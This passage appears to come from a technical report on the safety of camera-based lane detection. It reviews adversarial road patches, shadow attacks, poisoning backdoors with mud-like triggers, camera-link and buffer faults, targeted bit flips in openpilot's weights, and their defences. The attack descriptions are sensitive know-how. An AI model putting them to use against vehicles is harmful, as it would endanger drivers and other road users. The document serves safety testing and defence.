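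The team then tested a crossroads, where the painted lines stop. With Autopilot steering at about 40 kilometres per hour, the car followed the false line and ended up 5.1 metres to the side, in the oncoming lane. Jing and colleagues report that this took 0.918 seconds, less than a driver's reaction time. That figure is doubtful, because moving 5.1 metres sideways from a straight course in 0.918 seconds requires a sideways acceleration of at least 12 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can provide. The swerve must have taken longer, which would have given an attentive driver more time to respond.

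Tesla confirmed that the marks could change the car's behaviour, stressed that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix. The study describes a single swerve, without a success rate, on software that is now eight years old. Its diagnosis that the network was too sensitive to faint lines remains useful, but simply reducing that sensitivity is not the remedy, because a network also needs it to find worn paint.

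### The Dirty Road Patch attack

On a road with clear lane markings, a pattern has to mislead the network for much longer, because the steering angle can change only slightly between two camera frames. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) considered cars with a limit of 1.25 degrees per frame and calculated that, at 45 miles per hour, an error in a single frame moves the car by no more than 0.3 millimetres.

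One way to make a pattern work in more than one view is expectation over transformation (EoT). The attacker applies random shifts and rotations T to the pattern P and maximises the average loss,

maximise E[L(f(x with T(P)))].

This approach treats the views as independent of the attack, but in a moving car every steering error changes the next view. Sato and colleagues built this feedback into the optimisation. They used a simple motion model to calculate where each steering command would take the car, then warped the next frame of recorded footage to match the new position. They repeated this over the whole sequence.

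The steering calculation has no usable gradient, so the attack instead maximised the sideways slope of the path midway between the detected lines, summed over all frames. The pattern had to look like a dirty repair patch. It could contain only shades of grey darker than the lane paint, and any real lines it covered had to reappear on it unchanged. An attentive person would therefore still see the correct lane.

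The team attacked the lane detector of openpilot 0.7.0 on 40 recorded clips, once to the left and once to the right, which gave 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if, within 2.5 seconds, the lateral deviation exceeded 0.735 metres on a motorway or 0.285 metres on a local road. The team took 2.5 seconds as a driver's average reaction time. The LanEvil++ tests later used the same local-road threshold. Between 97.5 and 100 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the pattern had to be, and the average time to success was about 0.9 seconds.

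The comparison with simpler attacks shows how much the feedback matters.

| Patch length | Dirty Road Patch | EoT on a single frame | Drawn white line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The last column shows that even the best-placed 12-metre white line almost never moved the car out of a marked lane. The short stickers in the Tesla study therefore probably worked because the crossroads had no real lane lines.

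Those tests inserted the patch digitally. To check whether it would still work when printed and filmed by a real camera, the team built a 1:12-scale paper road and filmed it with openpilot's own device. With the patch, the software output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees predicted during optimisation. Without the patch, the angle was 0.9 degrees to the right. The effect persisted under 12 lighting levels, from dusk to an overcast midday.

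In closed-loop simulation, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming lorry in every run, from 18 starting positions. The team also drove a Toyota Camry at 28 miles per hour past cardboard boxes beside the lane. They fed lane-detection errors recorded in the simulation directly into the car's software, with no patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all 10 runs with the errors and in none of the 10 without them. Automatic emergency braking never activated. The study therefore tested the link from pattern to camera and the link from detection error to collision separately, and never tested the whole chain on a full-size road.

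### Later attacks

Later studies, including Sato and Chen's comparison of four lane-detection designs, tried other networks and other ways of delivering a pattern. In *Highway Hijackers*, Blazevic, Toch and Basic (2024) attacked four segmentation networks that steered a simulated car. The attack succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of runs when they inserted an optimised patch directly into the camera stream, but when they rendered the patch as an object in the scene, success rates ranged from 21 percent for ERFNet to 98 percent for ResNet-50. Each patch was optimised for a single frame, which probably explains much of the drop. Inserting a patch into the camera stream requires the attacker to already have access to the car's camera data.

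The study counted an attack as successful if the car left the road or if the network mostly failed to find two lines. With ResNet-50 and SCNN, every successful attack ended with the car stopped close to the lane centre. With ERFNet and RESA, the patch in the scene caused average lateral deviations of 2.71 and 1.64 metres. A single success rate therefore combines runs in which the network missed the lines with runs in which it misplaced them.

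*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack that needs no marks on the road. An object beside the road casts a shadow with bright gaps that the network mistakes for lane lines. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps, combines and slightly alters the best candidates, searched for the shapes that three networks most reliably mistook for markings. In simulation with openpilot, up to 100 percent of runs ended in a violation such as driving into the oncoming lane. On a real road, a car fitted with comma.ai's device left its lane and hit a barrier. In a separate simulated-driving study, 83.6 percent of participants did not notice the pattern.

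The bright gaps in the shadow resemble the stripe of light under a guard rail, so this kind of search can also help a safety engineer find environmental illusions worth testing.

Lou and colleagues give a similar example from online map construction. Two networks tended to draw roads as symmetric. Even without interference, one misread 31 of 100 asymmetric scenes, such as forks, and the other misread 60. The team searched for roadside positions where a torch or a printed patch would trigger this error. The attacks made up to 44 percent of the targeted routes unreachable on the resulting map, and they also worked on a real test vehicle in five scenes. Further training on asymmetric roads both improved the networks' accuracy and weakened the attacks.

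Adversarial inputs that cause a network to make errors do not always affect how the car drives. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some patches lead to unsafe driving. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that caused over 70 percent misdetection without affecting the complete driving system.

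### Filters and added noise

The easiest defence is to alter each image before the network receives it, to try to destroy the adversarial pattern. Sato and colleagues tried JPEG compression, coarser brightness steps, added Gaussian noise, median blurring and reconstruction by a second network. Each could stop the Dirty Road Patch when applied strongly enough, but at that strength it also made the car leave its lane on ordinary roads. At settings that did not disrupt normal driving, the attack still succeeded in 99 to 100 percent of cases. Filters also gave only limited protection against the shadow attack.

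*Securing the Lane* (2025), a comparison from Graz University of Technology, uses the same four networks and simulator as *Highway Hijackers* but reports a more favourable result for noise. Gaussian noise and adversarial training both significantly reduced the success of patch attacks without lowering accuracy, while Gaussian blur was not effective enough.

The type of patch may explain the disagreement. A patch optimised for one frame, like those in the earlier Graz study, can depend on fine detail that noise hides. The Dirty Road Patch optimisation allowed for blur and for errors in the car's position, which favours coarser patterns that survive filtering. Before relying on added noise as a defence, a manufacturer should therefore test it against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the noise and optimises the patch with it in place.

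### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. Instead of minimising the loss on the original images, it minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over δ in B.

Running a full PGD search for every training image is slow, so Bond and Lingg instead started from a random change and took one FGSM step. In one version they added a penalty, known as TRADES, on differences between the network's outputs for an image and for a perturbed copy. The table shows the F-measure over pixels and the symmetric best Dice (SBD) score, which measures how well whole predicted lines overlap the true ones.

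| Training | F-measure, clean → PGD | SBD, clean → PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.59 → 0.00 | 0.82 → 0.21 | 7 hours |
| Adversarial | 0.58 → 0.49 | 0.84 → 0.76 | 27 hours |
| Adversarial with TRADES | 0.59 → 0.48 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 23 hours |

The robust networks lost no accuracy on clean images, although adversarial training often reduces it. Bond and Lingg suggest that this is because the network was large and the training set, at 3,082 images, was small, so the perturbed images also served as ordinary data augmentation. With a much larger dataset, adversarial training might reduce accuracy on clean images.

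The robustness figures are probably too high. PGD may not find the most damaging change, and Bond and Lingg could not use AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, because it is designed mainly for classifiers. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* presents attacks designed for segmentation and concludes that evaluations with earlier attacks severely overestimated robustness. Some networks that had seemed robust after adversarial training had little or no protection. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity scored a newer adversarially trained network image by image and still found a clear lack of robustness. Neither study concerns lane detection, but Bond and Lingg's network also performs segmentation, so the 0.49 result needs to be retested with the newer attacks.

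Protection also depends on B, the set of changes used in training. A network trained against changes of 4 brightness steps has not learned to ignore a patch that completely changes a small area.

### A separate check on each line

Xu and colleagues left the lane detector unchanged and added a small second network to check its output. For each detected line, their software cuts out the strip of image along it and straightens the strip to remove the effects of bends and perspective. The second network then classifies the strip as a real or a false line. They trained this network on real TuSimple lines and on artificial curves that start on a real line and drift away from it. The check reduced LaneNet's speed only from 29.8 to 27 frames per second.

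An ordinary PGD attack on LaneNet got 3.9 percent of its false lines past the verifier. The adaptive version raised this to 9.8 percent by first making LaneNet detect a false line and then altering the pixels along that line to get it past the verifier. In both cases the verifier also rejected about 4 percent of real lines. Allowing fewer of these false alarms weakens the defence considerably, as the next table shows. The patch in its last column shrinks with distance, as an object lying on the road would.

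| Real lines rejected | False lines missed, ordinary PGD | False lines missed, adaptive PGD | False lines missed, adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

False alarms matter because the check runs on every frame. With two lines and 20 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent wrongly rejects two lines per second on average. A tracker can bridge isolated gaps, but rejections are likely to cluster where the paint is unusual. If the manufacturer lowers the rate to 1 percent to avoid this, half of the false lines from the adaptive PGD attack pass the check.

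The adaptive attack was also weaker than it could be. The straightening step has no usable gradient, so the attacker had to attack the two networks one after the other, and the second stage could undo some of the first. Repeating both stages up to four times did not help, and only 4.4 percent of the false lines then passed. Xu and colleagues leave a differentiable attack on both networks at once to future work. The 9.8 percent comes from one imperfect attack, so it is not an upper limit.

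Even a perfect verifier would only turn a false line into a missing one, which the rest of the system can detect, but it would not restore the true line. Tracking over time is another partial safeguard. In the shadow study, it kept the system from accepting 58.5 to 68.0 percent of the false lines.

### Hidden backdoors

A network can pass all of these tests and still contain a backdoor, a wrong response planted through the training data. The attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the training images and changes their lane labels, so the network learns to shift or drop the lines whenever the trigger appears. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used mud-like brown spots as the trigger. With 10 percent of the training images altered, LaneATT's accuracy on clean images was 95.01 percent, compared with 95.78 percent without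 the backdoor. A small vehicle steered by the altered network left its lane in 5 to 10 percent of runs on a clean track and in 90 to 95 percent with mud-patterned stickers on it. Clean test images do not reveal the backdoor because they do not contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*). Random noise is very unlikely to reproduce the trigger, PGD with a bound of a few brightness steps cannot produce a brown spot on grey asphalt, and a patch search may stop at a different pattern that works. Retraining on clean data does not reliably remove the backdoor either. Fifty further passes through the clean training set reduced the attack's success by only 7.41 percent. A manufacturer therefore has to control where its training images and labels come from and who can change them, as well as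 test the finished network.

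## Camera faults and corrupted frames

Shadows, patches and triggers change what the camera sees, but a frame can also change after the camera has captured it. The frame passes through a cable, several chips and software on its way to the network, and a fault in any of them can alter the image even on an ordinary road. Such a change counts as a corruption because nobody chooses it to mislead the network. Most of these faults are malfunctions, so they fall under ISO 26262 rather than SOTIF.

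### From the sensor to the network

The first faults arise on the sensor. A pixel that no longer responds leaves a dark or bright dot in the same place in every frame. A fault in the circuits that serve a row or column leaves a complete line, and banding covers the image with parallel stripes. Camera firmware can fill in known defective pixels from their neighbours, so the dangerous defects are mainly the undetected ones.

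The camera then sends the image row by row over a serial link. In the widely used MIPI CSI-2 protocol, each row travels as a packet that contains a header, the pixel values and a checksum, and short packets mark the start and end of the frame. Interference can flip bits, and a loose connector can lose a few rows or the rest of the frame. Lost rows leave a stripe in the image if the receiver keeps the gap, but if it closes the gap, everything below moves up. With the example camera, closing a gap of five rows above the horizon moves a marking from 30 rows below the assumed horizon to 25. The calculated distance to the marking rises from 40 to 48 metres, and its calculated sideways offset rises from 1.8 to 2.16 metres.

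The image signal processor (ISP) can skip any of its steps or perform it incorrectly. Without demosaicing, each pixel has only one of its three colour values, and the image becomes a greenish mosaic. A lens bends each colour slightly differently, so without correction for this chromatic aberration, coloured fringes appear along edges. These fringes would lie directly on lane markings, which consist mostly of two long edges.

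The driver, the software that receives frames from the hardware, stores each frame in a block of memory called a buffer, from which the network reads it. The driver usually rotates through several buffers. If the camera overwrites a buffer while the network is still reading it, the network receives the top of one frame and the bottom of another. This is often harmless. At 31 metres per second with a heading error of one degree, the car drifts only 2.7 centimetres between frames at 20 frames per second, so the lane lines barely shift at the seam. Other buffer faults are worse. The driver can deliver frames in the wrong order, deliver the same frame repeatedly, or pass on the rear camera's buffer, which would give the network a sharp picture of real lane lines behind the car instead of ahead of it.

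Finally, the software has to use the correct memory layout for the pixels, including the length of each row and the order of the colours. If it swaps red and blue, white paint and grey asphalt look the same as before, so a quick look may not reveal the error. But a yellow line with red, green and blue values of 230, 190 and 40 turns light blue, and its brightness drops from 185 to 150. Its contrast against asphalt with a brightness of 90 falls by more than a third.

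### A catalogue of faults and a toolkit

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by root cause. The accompanying toolkit has 94 routines that imitate the faults on recorded data, 41 of them for cameras.

| Category | Camera routines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 15 | Cracked lens, dead pixels, banding, missing colour filter |
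| Environmental | 13 | Rain, dirt on the window, condensation, flare |
| Calibration | 4 | Defocus, wrong white balance, lens distortion, shifted mounting |
| Software | 6 | Failed demosaicing, lost data, frozen stream, delayed frames |
| Synergistic (combined causes) | 3 | Cracked lens with condensation, shifted mounting in fog |

Faults that vary in strength have four severity levels, from mild to extreme. The toolkit applies faults in bursts of consecutive frames and records the cause, severity and random seed for each frame, so another team can reproduce a run exactly. The lost-data routine removes rows, blocks or the rest of a frame. The frozen-stream routine repeats the last healthy frame for the whole burst. The delay routine delivers each frame one, two, four or eight frames late, which is 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at the dataset's 10 frames per second. A car at 31 metres per second travels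 between 3 and 25 metres in that time.

The six software routines omit some important faults, such as reading rows at the wrong length and swapping the colour order. The toolkit works on finished images, so it can add the symptoms of an ISP fault but cannot show how a real ISP would process a damaged raw image. It draws dead pixels in small clusters to keep them visible, although real ones are usually isolated.

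Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the severity levels against damaged cameras, and they advise reading results as evidence of sensitivity, not as quantitative safety figures. They illustrate the faults on single frames and report no tests of a perception network. Their work gives testers a good checklist and a repeatable way to run it, but does not show how often each fault occurs or how much harm it does.

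### GM's virtual camera

In *How GM “breaks” camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles*, Rai (2026), an engineering manager at General Motors, describes a test that starts earlier in the chain. Rai says that most real sensors cannot produce a truncated or frozen frame on request, so engineers had to wait for a rare fault to recur in a vehicle or handle the cables until something went wrong.

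GM's solution replaces the camera on the cable with a programmable chip. The chip generates a valid CSI-2 stream and alters the packets as they leave, without adding delay. It can send wrong checksums and damaged headers, leave out the markers that end a row or frame, drop or shorten rows, freeze the image and change pixel values. A companion board can break or short the connection or add electrical noise. The car's central computer triggers each fault and specifies the frame number, so the same test can be repeated after a software change.

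This set-up runs the real receiver, driver and diagnostic software, unlike a toolkit that edits stored images, so it can show whether the diagnostics detect a damaged frame. However, the images come from a test-pattern generator and contain no road, so the system as Rai describes it cannot show where a lane detector would draw its lines in a damaged frame that the diagnostics miss. Rai also gives no detection rates. A manufacturer could test the lane detector by sending recorded road video through the same injector and logging the lane lines alongside the diagnostic messages.

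### Damaged images in detection and driving tests

The best-known experiments on camera failures are in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020). The paper uses failure mode and effects analysis to list how the lens, camera body, colour filter, sensor and image signal processor can each fail, and what the resulting image looks like. This method normally also rates the risk of each failure, but Ceccarelli and Secci had no data for doing so.

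They then applied 130 variants of these failures to about 500 street photographs and ran six object detectors on them. They scored each detector by average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Banding and dead pixels did little damage, even with 500 dead pixels in an image, and the largest fall was from 88 to 84 percent. Uncorrected chromatic aberration was far more harmful. Its mildest form reduced the score of one detector, FastBox, from 87 to 23 percent, and its strongest form reduced it to less than 1 percent.

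Failures of the colour filter and of demosaicing looked even worse, and four of the six detectors scored zero without demosaicing. However, these results are less reliable. The routine that simulated failed demosaicing doubled the image's width and height, and some detectors could not process images of that size. Another detector crashed on the images without a colour filter, which suggests that the image format may also have caused some of the poor results there.

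In the second experiment, a driving agent steered a simulated car using a single camera. Ceccarelli and Secci ran 150 drives with clean images and 150 with each of 17 camera failures. The car had 4 collisions with clean images, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with banding. Black images, strong blur, noise, condensation and a cracked lens produced the worst results. Even with a completely black image, some drives on straight roads counted as successful because the car rolled forward without hitting anything. Most collisions happened in turns. The images were often good enough to reveal a vehicle directly ahead but too poor for the agent to work out its own path, which it must do to keep its lane.

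The agent tolerated minor faults partly because its training had included blur, noise, missing pixels and colour changes. Neither experiment used a lane detector, and the mild effect of banding may not carry over to one, because a long thin stripe looks much more like a lane line than like a car.

In *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari filmed traffic with a camera placed next to a coin-sized crack in a windscreen. The object detector missed a vehicle in one frame and reported a nonexistent one in another. In one case the crack raised the detector's confidence in a real car from 0.75 to 0.92, so a fault does not necessarily lower a network's confidence in its output.

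Prabhakar and colleagues also overlaid cracks on public driving images. On the BDD100K dataset, average precision for pedestrians fell from 66 to 54 percent with photographed cracks and to 26 percent with simulated ones, so the simulation may exaggerate the harm. On KITTI, photographed cracks appeared to raise the score for pedestrians from 26 to 70 percent. Damaged glass is unlikely to explain this improvement, so the comparison on that dataset is doubtful. The researchers call these images adversarial samples, but nobody had optimised the cracks, so in this report they count as corruptions.

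### Can a fault act like an adversarial input?

A tiny adversarial change does far more harm than random noise of the same strength, about 1,300 times more in the earlier linear example. A camera fault has no connection to the network's gradients, so it is very unlikely to match such a change by accident. The driving experiment is consistent with this argument, since one arbitrary dead pixel left the number of collisions almost unchanged, although an attacker who chooses the right pixel can sometimes change a classifier's answer.

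Camera faults can also make large changes that affect neighbouring pixels together, such as blanking out a column, moving half the image or replacing all of it. If the damaged image still looks like a road, such a fault can have an effect that an attacker would need optimisation to achieve. The cracked windscreen showed this for vehicle detection when it caused a false detection that nobody had planned. In the three lane-line cases that follow, the geometry is exact, but the network's response is inferred.

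Suppose the centre column of the sensor is stuck at white. That column (u = 0) projects to X = 0 on the ground at every distance, so it looks like a painted line running under the middle of the car. If the tracker uses it as the left edge of the lane, and the true right line is at 1.8 metres, the calculated midline lies 0.9 metres to the right of the car's centre.

The stuck column moves with the car, whereas a sealed crack stays in place, so a car that mistakes the crack for a line settles into a new position. With the stuck column, the true right line gets closer as the car moves right, but the false left line stays at the car's centre. The midline between them reaches the centre only when the right line does too, and the car is then straddling the edge of its lane. A tracker that rejects lanes narrower than 2.5 metres would prevent this from the start, because the false lane is only 1.8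 metres wide.

Ceccarelli and Secci tested a black line down the centre of the image. The object detectors and the driving agent both tolerated it, but neither detects lane lines, and a thin black line looks less like lane paint than a white one does.

### A row length that is wrong by one pixel

Memory holds an image as one long sequence of values. To find the pixel in row r and column c, the software multiplies the row number by the row length W and adds the column number. Suppose W is 1,280, but the software uses 1,281. It then reads position

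1281r + c = 1280r + (c + r),

which holds the pixel from column c + r. Everything in row r therefore appears r pixels too far to the left. Each row shifts one pixel further than the row above it, and a vertical line becomes a 45-degree one.

On the road, the result is surprisingly orderly. Let the horizon lie at row 360 of the example camera's image. A marking v rows below the horizon is in row 360 + v and moves left by that many pixels, so its calculated position becomes

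X′ = (u − 360 − v)h/v = X − 0.36Z − 1.2.

At any distance, all lines shift by the same amount. They stay straight and parallel, and the lane is still 3.6 metres wide, but it heads about 20 degrees to the left. A plausibility check on lane width would accept this lane, but a comparison with the previous frame would reject it, because a car cannot turn 20 degrees in a twentieth of a second.

When software reads an image with a slightly wrong row length, parts that run off the left edge reappear on the right, which adds lines sloping the other way and a diagonal seam. A network that has never seen such an image might find no lanes, or follow the seam. A larger error in the row length could be less dangerous because the picture would no longer resemble a road. For example, if the software overlooked 16 pixels of padding at the end of each row, a vertical line would end up within four degrees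 of horizontal. This is easy to test by rereading stored images with the wrong row length and running the lane detector on them.

### A frame that freezes for half a second

At 31 metres per second, or about 112 kilometres per hour, a car covers 15.5 metres in half a second. If the image freezes for that long while the car is heading one degree off the lane's direction, the car drifts

15.5 × sin 1° = 0.27 metres

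sideways, and the reported lane lines do not move at all. If the car is entering a bend with a radius of 500 metres and continues straight ahead, the lane curves away by another 15.5²/(2 × 500) = 0.24 metres. The network may place every line correctly and with high confidence, since nothing is wrong with the image except its age.

The controller can make matters worse by continuing to correct an error it has already fixed. Suppose the frozen frame shows the car pointing one degree to the left, and the controller turns it back at 4 degrees per second. The car is straight after a quarter of a second, but the image still shows it pointing left, so the controller keeps turning. By the end of a half-second freeze, the car points one degree to the right.

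A drift of 0.27 metres is well short of the 0.735-metre motorway threshold that Sato and colleagues used for the Dirty Road Patch. With a constant heading error of one degree, the image would have to stay frozen for 1.4 seconds for the car to drift that far. The toolkit and GM's injector can both freeze an image, but their published accounts include no driving test to check these figures against.

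### Which checks catch which faults

Cars can check for damaged frames in four main ways. A checksum is a number calculated from the data before transmission, which the receiver recalculates and compares with the original. A frame counter increases by one with each frame, and a timestamp records when the camera took it. Plausibility checks test whether the image or the detected lanes make sense. The table shows what each method can detect in principle, based on how it works rather than on measured detection rates.

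| Fault | Checksum on the link | Frame counter | Timestamp | Plausibility check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits flipped on the cable | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Rows missing from a frame | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Frames lost or out of order | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Old buffer delivered again | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camera repeats an image with a new number and time | No | No | No | Yes |
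| Every frame late by the same amount | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Failed demosaicing | No | No | No | Often |
| Wrong row length or colour order | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Dead pixels, cracked lens | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Deliberate change with all numbers recalculated | No | No | No | Sometimes |

A 16-bit checksum, as in CSI-2, misses about one in 65,536 randomly corrupted rows. Its larger weakness is that it protects data only from when one device calculates it until another checks it. It can't detect sensor faults that corrupt pixels before the calculation, or ISP, driver and buffer faults that occur after the check. It also can't detect a missing row, so the receiver has to count the rows before it accepts a frame.

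A timestamp is useful only if the camera sets it during the exposure. If the driver software sets it when the frame arrives, a frame that spent half a second in a queue looks new. With correct timestamps, a system can reject frames older than 0.1 seconds. A car moving at 31 metres per second then travels at most 3.1 metres between the capture of a frame and its acceptance, and drifts at most about 5 centimetres sideways if its heading is one degree off the lane.

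Sensor noise helps detect a frozen image. Two real exposures differ in some pixels even when the car is parked, so two identical frames almost certainly mean a fault, unless both are entirely black or overexposed. Comparing only neighbouring frames would miss a fault that repeats a short sequence of images.

A check for wrong row lengths and colour orders should cover the whole path from the camera to the network. The camera could send a known pattern of coloured vertical stripes when the car starts, and the software could verify it in the buffer that the network reads. A wrong row length would tilt the stripes, and a wrong colour order would change their colours. A marker value at the end of each row would let the software check row length in every frame.

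Possenti and colleagues recommend checking timestamps and frame sequences to detect software faults, and comparing sensors to detect calibration faults. They warn that redundant sensors are not enough on their own. A camera that has shifted in its mounting still delivers sharp, correctly numbered frames, and software that combines the sensors may keep relying on its data.

None of the four methods reliably stops deliberate tampering. Calculating a checksum requires no secret key, so anyone who can change the pixels on the cable can also supply a matching checksum, counter and timestamp. GM's injector generates checksums, so it can send altered rows that the receiver accepts as valid. This makes it useful for testing what happens when the checks miss altered data.

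A message authentication code resembles a checksum but gives stronger protection, because calculating it requires a secret key that only the camera and the receiver hold. It should also cover the frame number and time, because otherwise an attacker could replay old, genuine frames. Authentication does not protect against someone who controls the camera or the software behind the receiver, or against the Dirty Road Patch, which a working camera records accurately.

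### Bit flips in the network's weights

A fault can damage the network while leaving the image intact. The network's weights, the parameters set in training, are stored in memory while the car drives, and radiation or a low supply voltage can flip individual bits there. Unlike a damaged frame, which is gone when the next one arrives, a flipped bit affects every frame until the software reloads the weights.

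*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests such faults on openpilot 0.8.9 in a driving simulator. Its method, STAFI, flips two bits in the network's weights. It first ranks the weights by (gradient × weight)², an estimate of how much each one affects the predicted path, and keeps the top 100. It then tries flipping individual bits in those weights, selects the one that shifts the path most in a chosen direction, such as left or right, and repeats the search for the second bit. During the drive, STAFI uses rules derived from a hazard analysis to decide when to flip the bits, for example when the car is already close to a lane line.

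| Choice of bits | Moment of the flip | Runs with a lane-departure hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | None | 1% |
| Random | Random | 1% |
| Search | Random | 68% |
| Search | Chosen by rules | 76% |

Random and searched faults differ in the same way that noise and adversarial inputs do for images. There are more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, so a random pair will almost never be dangerous. Timing added much less than the choice of bits.

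The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of searching for the right weight, because the random flips changed only signs, while the search could also change exponents. In a 32-bit number smaller than 1, flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, while flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by about one part in ten million. A fairer baseline would flip bits chosen at random from all positions.

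Standard error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit per memory word and detects two, but cannot repair two. Zhao and colleagues chose double flips on the grounds that this memory cannot correct them, but their published search has no rule keeping both flips in one word. The memory would repair two flips in different words, and would at least report an error if they were in the same word. The hazard rates therefore apply mainly to computers that lack such memory or ignore its warnings.

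In a smaller test on openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network, bit flips chosen by search caused lane-departure hazards in 50 percent of runs. Random flips among the 50 highest-ranked weights caused them in 2.5 percent. The weakness is therefore not limited to the older design with explicit lane lines.

None of the image checks can detect these faults, because the frames are intact. The software can instead calculate a checksum over the stored weights at regular intervals and compare it with the original value. The interval has to be short, because the hazard appeared after an average of 1.3 seconds when the search targeted steering to the right.

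### Errors that disappear before they reach the steering

Many errors never affect the car's movement, because later software filters or overrides them. Gan, Whatmough and colleagues measured this in *BRAUM* (2022), using simulations of Autoware, an open-source system for driverless cars. They injected 14,196 errors into 23 of its software components and counted how many visibly altered the commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. The errors included flipped bits in the processor, changed labels and boxes for detected objects, false positions, and random values that imitated software bugs.

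No error in the seven perception components reached these commands. Autoware compares objects that the camera detects with those from lidar and discards camera detections without a match. It later adds the raw lidar points to its map of obstacles, so an object that the camera misses still appears there. But between 69 and 100 percent of errors got through in the last three stages that handle driving decisions and speed and steering commands. One of these stages, which smooths the commands with a low-pass filter, let through about 60 percent of errors that changed a value by up to 10 percent and all of the large ones.

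The zero result for perception does not transfer to lane detection, because the injected errors concerned objects, which lidar can measure independently. A lane-centring system that steers by a single camera has no second source for the lane lines. A frozen or sheared image displaces both lines together, so comparing the two lines will not reveal the fault. Gan and colleagues do not claim that their results hold for other driving software.

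The measure may also miss slow errors. A command counted as corrupted only if it lay outside its normal range by more than three times the average value. A slight, steady pull to one side would count as masked, although it could carry a car out of its lane over several seconds.

BRAUM, a protection system built on these findings, detects values far from the average of the last 10 frames, then recalculates them or replaces them with a value closer to that average. For the final command stage, it cut the share of errors that got through from 81 to 8 percent. Nearly all the remaining failures were false alarms, in which the system treated a genuine sudden change as an error and overwrote it. A lane tracker with a similar check would have the same problem when a frozen camera recovers. After a half-second freeze, the lines jump by 0.27 metres, and the check may reject the first correct frame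 because it differs from the stale ones.

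## From detection error to lane departure

A detection error becomes dangerous only when it changes the car's path, and a test on single images cannot show whether it does. Zhang and colleagues found that road damage lowered accuracy less than any other group of illusions, yet openpilot was off course in most frames with road damage. Whether an error leads to a lane departure depends on where it lies in the image, how long it lasts and how the rest of the car responds.

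### Twenty pixels in metres

With the LanEvil++ camera, whose 1,280-pixel image and 90-degree view give a focal length of 640 pixels, a sideways error of e pixels at a distance of Z metres is

eZ/640 metres

on the road. TuSimple's tolerance of 20 pixels corresponds to 0.31 metres at a distance of 10 metres, 0.63 at 20 and 1.25 at 40.

The scoring rule samples rows at equal intervals in the image, and most of those rows show the road just in front of the car. If the camera sits 1.2 metres above the road and the horizon lies halfway up a 720-row image, only the top five of the 35 sampled rows below the horizon show road more than 15 metres ahead. A predicted line that is right on the other 30 rows has an accuracy of 0.857, so it counts as correct even if it is wrong everywhere beyond 15 metres. At 30 metres per second, the car covers that distance in half a second.

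The rule can also reject harmless predictions. If the network shifts both lines of the car's lane 30 centimetres to the same side, the predicted lines are more than 20 pixels from the true ones on every sampled row nearer than about 9 metres, and their accuracy is only 0.23. A car that follows them would still drive parallel to its lane, 30 centimetres off centre.

### How steering absorbs or enlarges an error

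The tracker smooths away part of a brief error, and limits on the steering reduce the effect of the rest. Sato and Chen allowed the steering angle to change by up to 0.25 degrees per command, with 100 commands per second, and modelled a Toyota RAV4 with a wheelbase L of 2.65 metres. If the front wheels turn one degree for every 16 degrees at the steering wheel, they turn at a rate r of at most 0.027 radians per second.

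The kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and ignores tyre slip, shows what follows. At speed v, a small front-wheel angle δ changes the car's heading at a rate of vδ/L. If a false lane makes the controller steer at the limit for a time τ, the car moves sideways by

v²rτ³/(6L).

At 20 metres per second, an error of half a second moves the car only 9 centimetres while it lasts. But the wheels are then still turned and the car is heading out of its lane. Even if the controller starts to correct at once, also at the limit, the deviation grows to a maximum of about

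1.94 v²rτ³/L,

almost 12 times as much. The maximum is 8 millimetres for an error of 0.1 seconds, 12 centimetres for 0.25 seconds and one metre for half a second. Doubling the duration multiplies the deviation by eight, which is why a few bad frames barely matter and a run of ten can put the car over the line. These figures assume the fastest steering the limit allows, and most false lines would cause less.

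Small errors can have the same result if they persist. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) describes a simulated drive in which a network's steering error stayed below one degree, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. One of the networks passed 75 of 90 scenarios when tested on images, but failed 57 of those 75 when it steered the car. No scenario failed on images and passed in driving.

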